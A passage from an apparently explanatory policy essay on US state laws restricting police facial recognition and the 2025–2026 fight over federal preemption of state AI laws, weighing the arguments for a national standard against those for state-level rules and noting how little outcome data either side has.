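California acted too soon to learn from the results of San Francisco's ban. Smyth reported that, within months of the ban, the state imposed a three-year moratorium on facial recognition with police body cameras. Legislators could respond to the city's concerns, but there was almost no experience with the ban to study.

Maine passed its law in 2021, a year after its city of Portland banned the technology. The Massachusetts commission called the law the broadest restriction in the nation. The law routes in-state searches through the motor vehicle bureau and requires public logs of each request, including the race and sex of the person under investigation. But it lets police use evidence from someone else's search when they are investigating a specific crime, an exception that many city bans also contain.

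Local use of the technology has also prompted state action. New York paused facial recognition in schools after an upstate district adopted it and faced a lawsuit. In Ohio, Attorney General Dave Yost headed off a restrictive law, at least for a time, by reviewing how agencies had used the state's image database. He reported finding no mass surveillance or political targeting. Smyth quotes a critic who was not reassured, but the review examined actual use, which few of the other debates did.

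### Congress and the dispute over preemption

Congress took an interest before the local bans had any results. A House committee opened a series of hearings on facial recognition on May 22, 2019, eight days after San Francisco's vote and before its ban took effect. A 2020 bill, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, would have withheld some federal grants from states and cities without similar limits of their own. This would have encouraged more local bans whether or not there was evidence that the existing ones worked.

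Since 2025, the larger dispute has been over federal preemption of state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law to preempt them, with an exception for state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Bans on police facial recognition would probably survive such a law, but rules for companies, such as New York City's on hiring tools and Illinois's on AI therapy, would be more at risk.

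EPIC argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase state laws, and it has contested every preemption effort since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress has more power to preempt them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After the Democratic victories in November's midterm elections, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard was possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

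The case against a patchwork of state laws is that a company with one national product may have to meet dozens of different definitions, audits and notice rules, which small firms are least able to afford. A large state can also set policy for the others, as Illinois did when its privacy law led Clearview to give up most private sales nationwide. The case for state laws is that Congress has been slow to act, states can respond to harms as they appear, and a mistake in one state does less damage than a mistake in federal law.

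Neither side has much outcome data. Nobody has measured what users lost when companies withdrew products from Illinois, or whether New York City's law made hiring fairer. The best estimate of the losses a restriction causes comes from Italy's national block on ChatGPT, not from any American state law.

Preemption would also affect what researchers can learn later. If Congress suspended state laws for ten years without passing a rule of its own, researchers would have few restricted places left to study. A single federal rule would leave them no unrestricted places for comparison. A three-year preemption might be more informative, because state laws would stop and restart on known dates, as access to ChatGPT did in Italy. Researchers could compare states that lost a law with states that never had one, if someone had recorded the outcomes before the preemption began.
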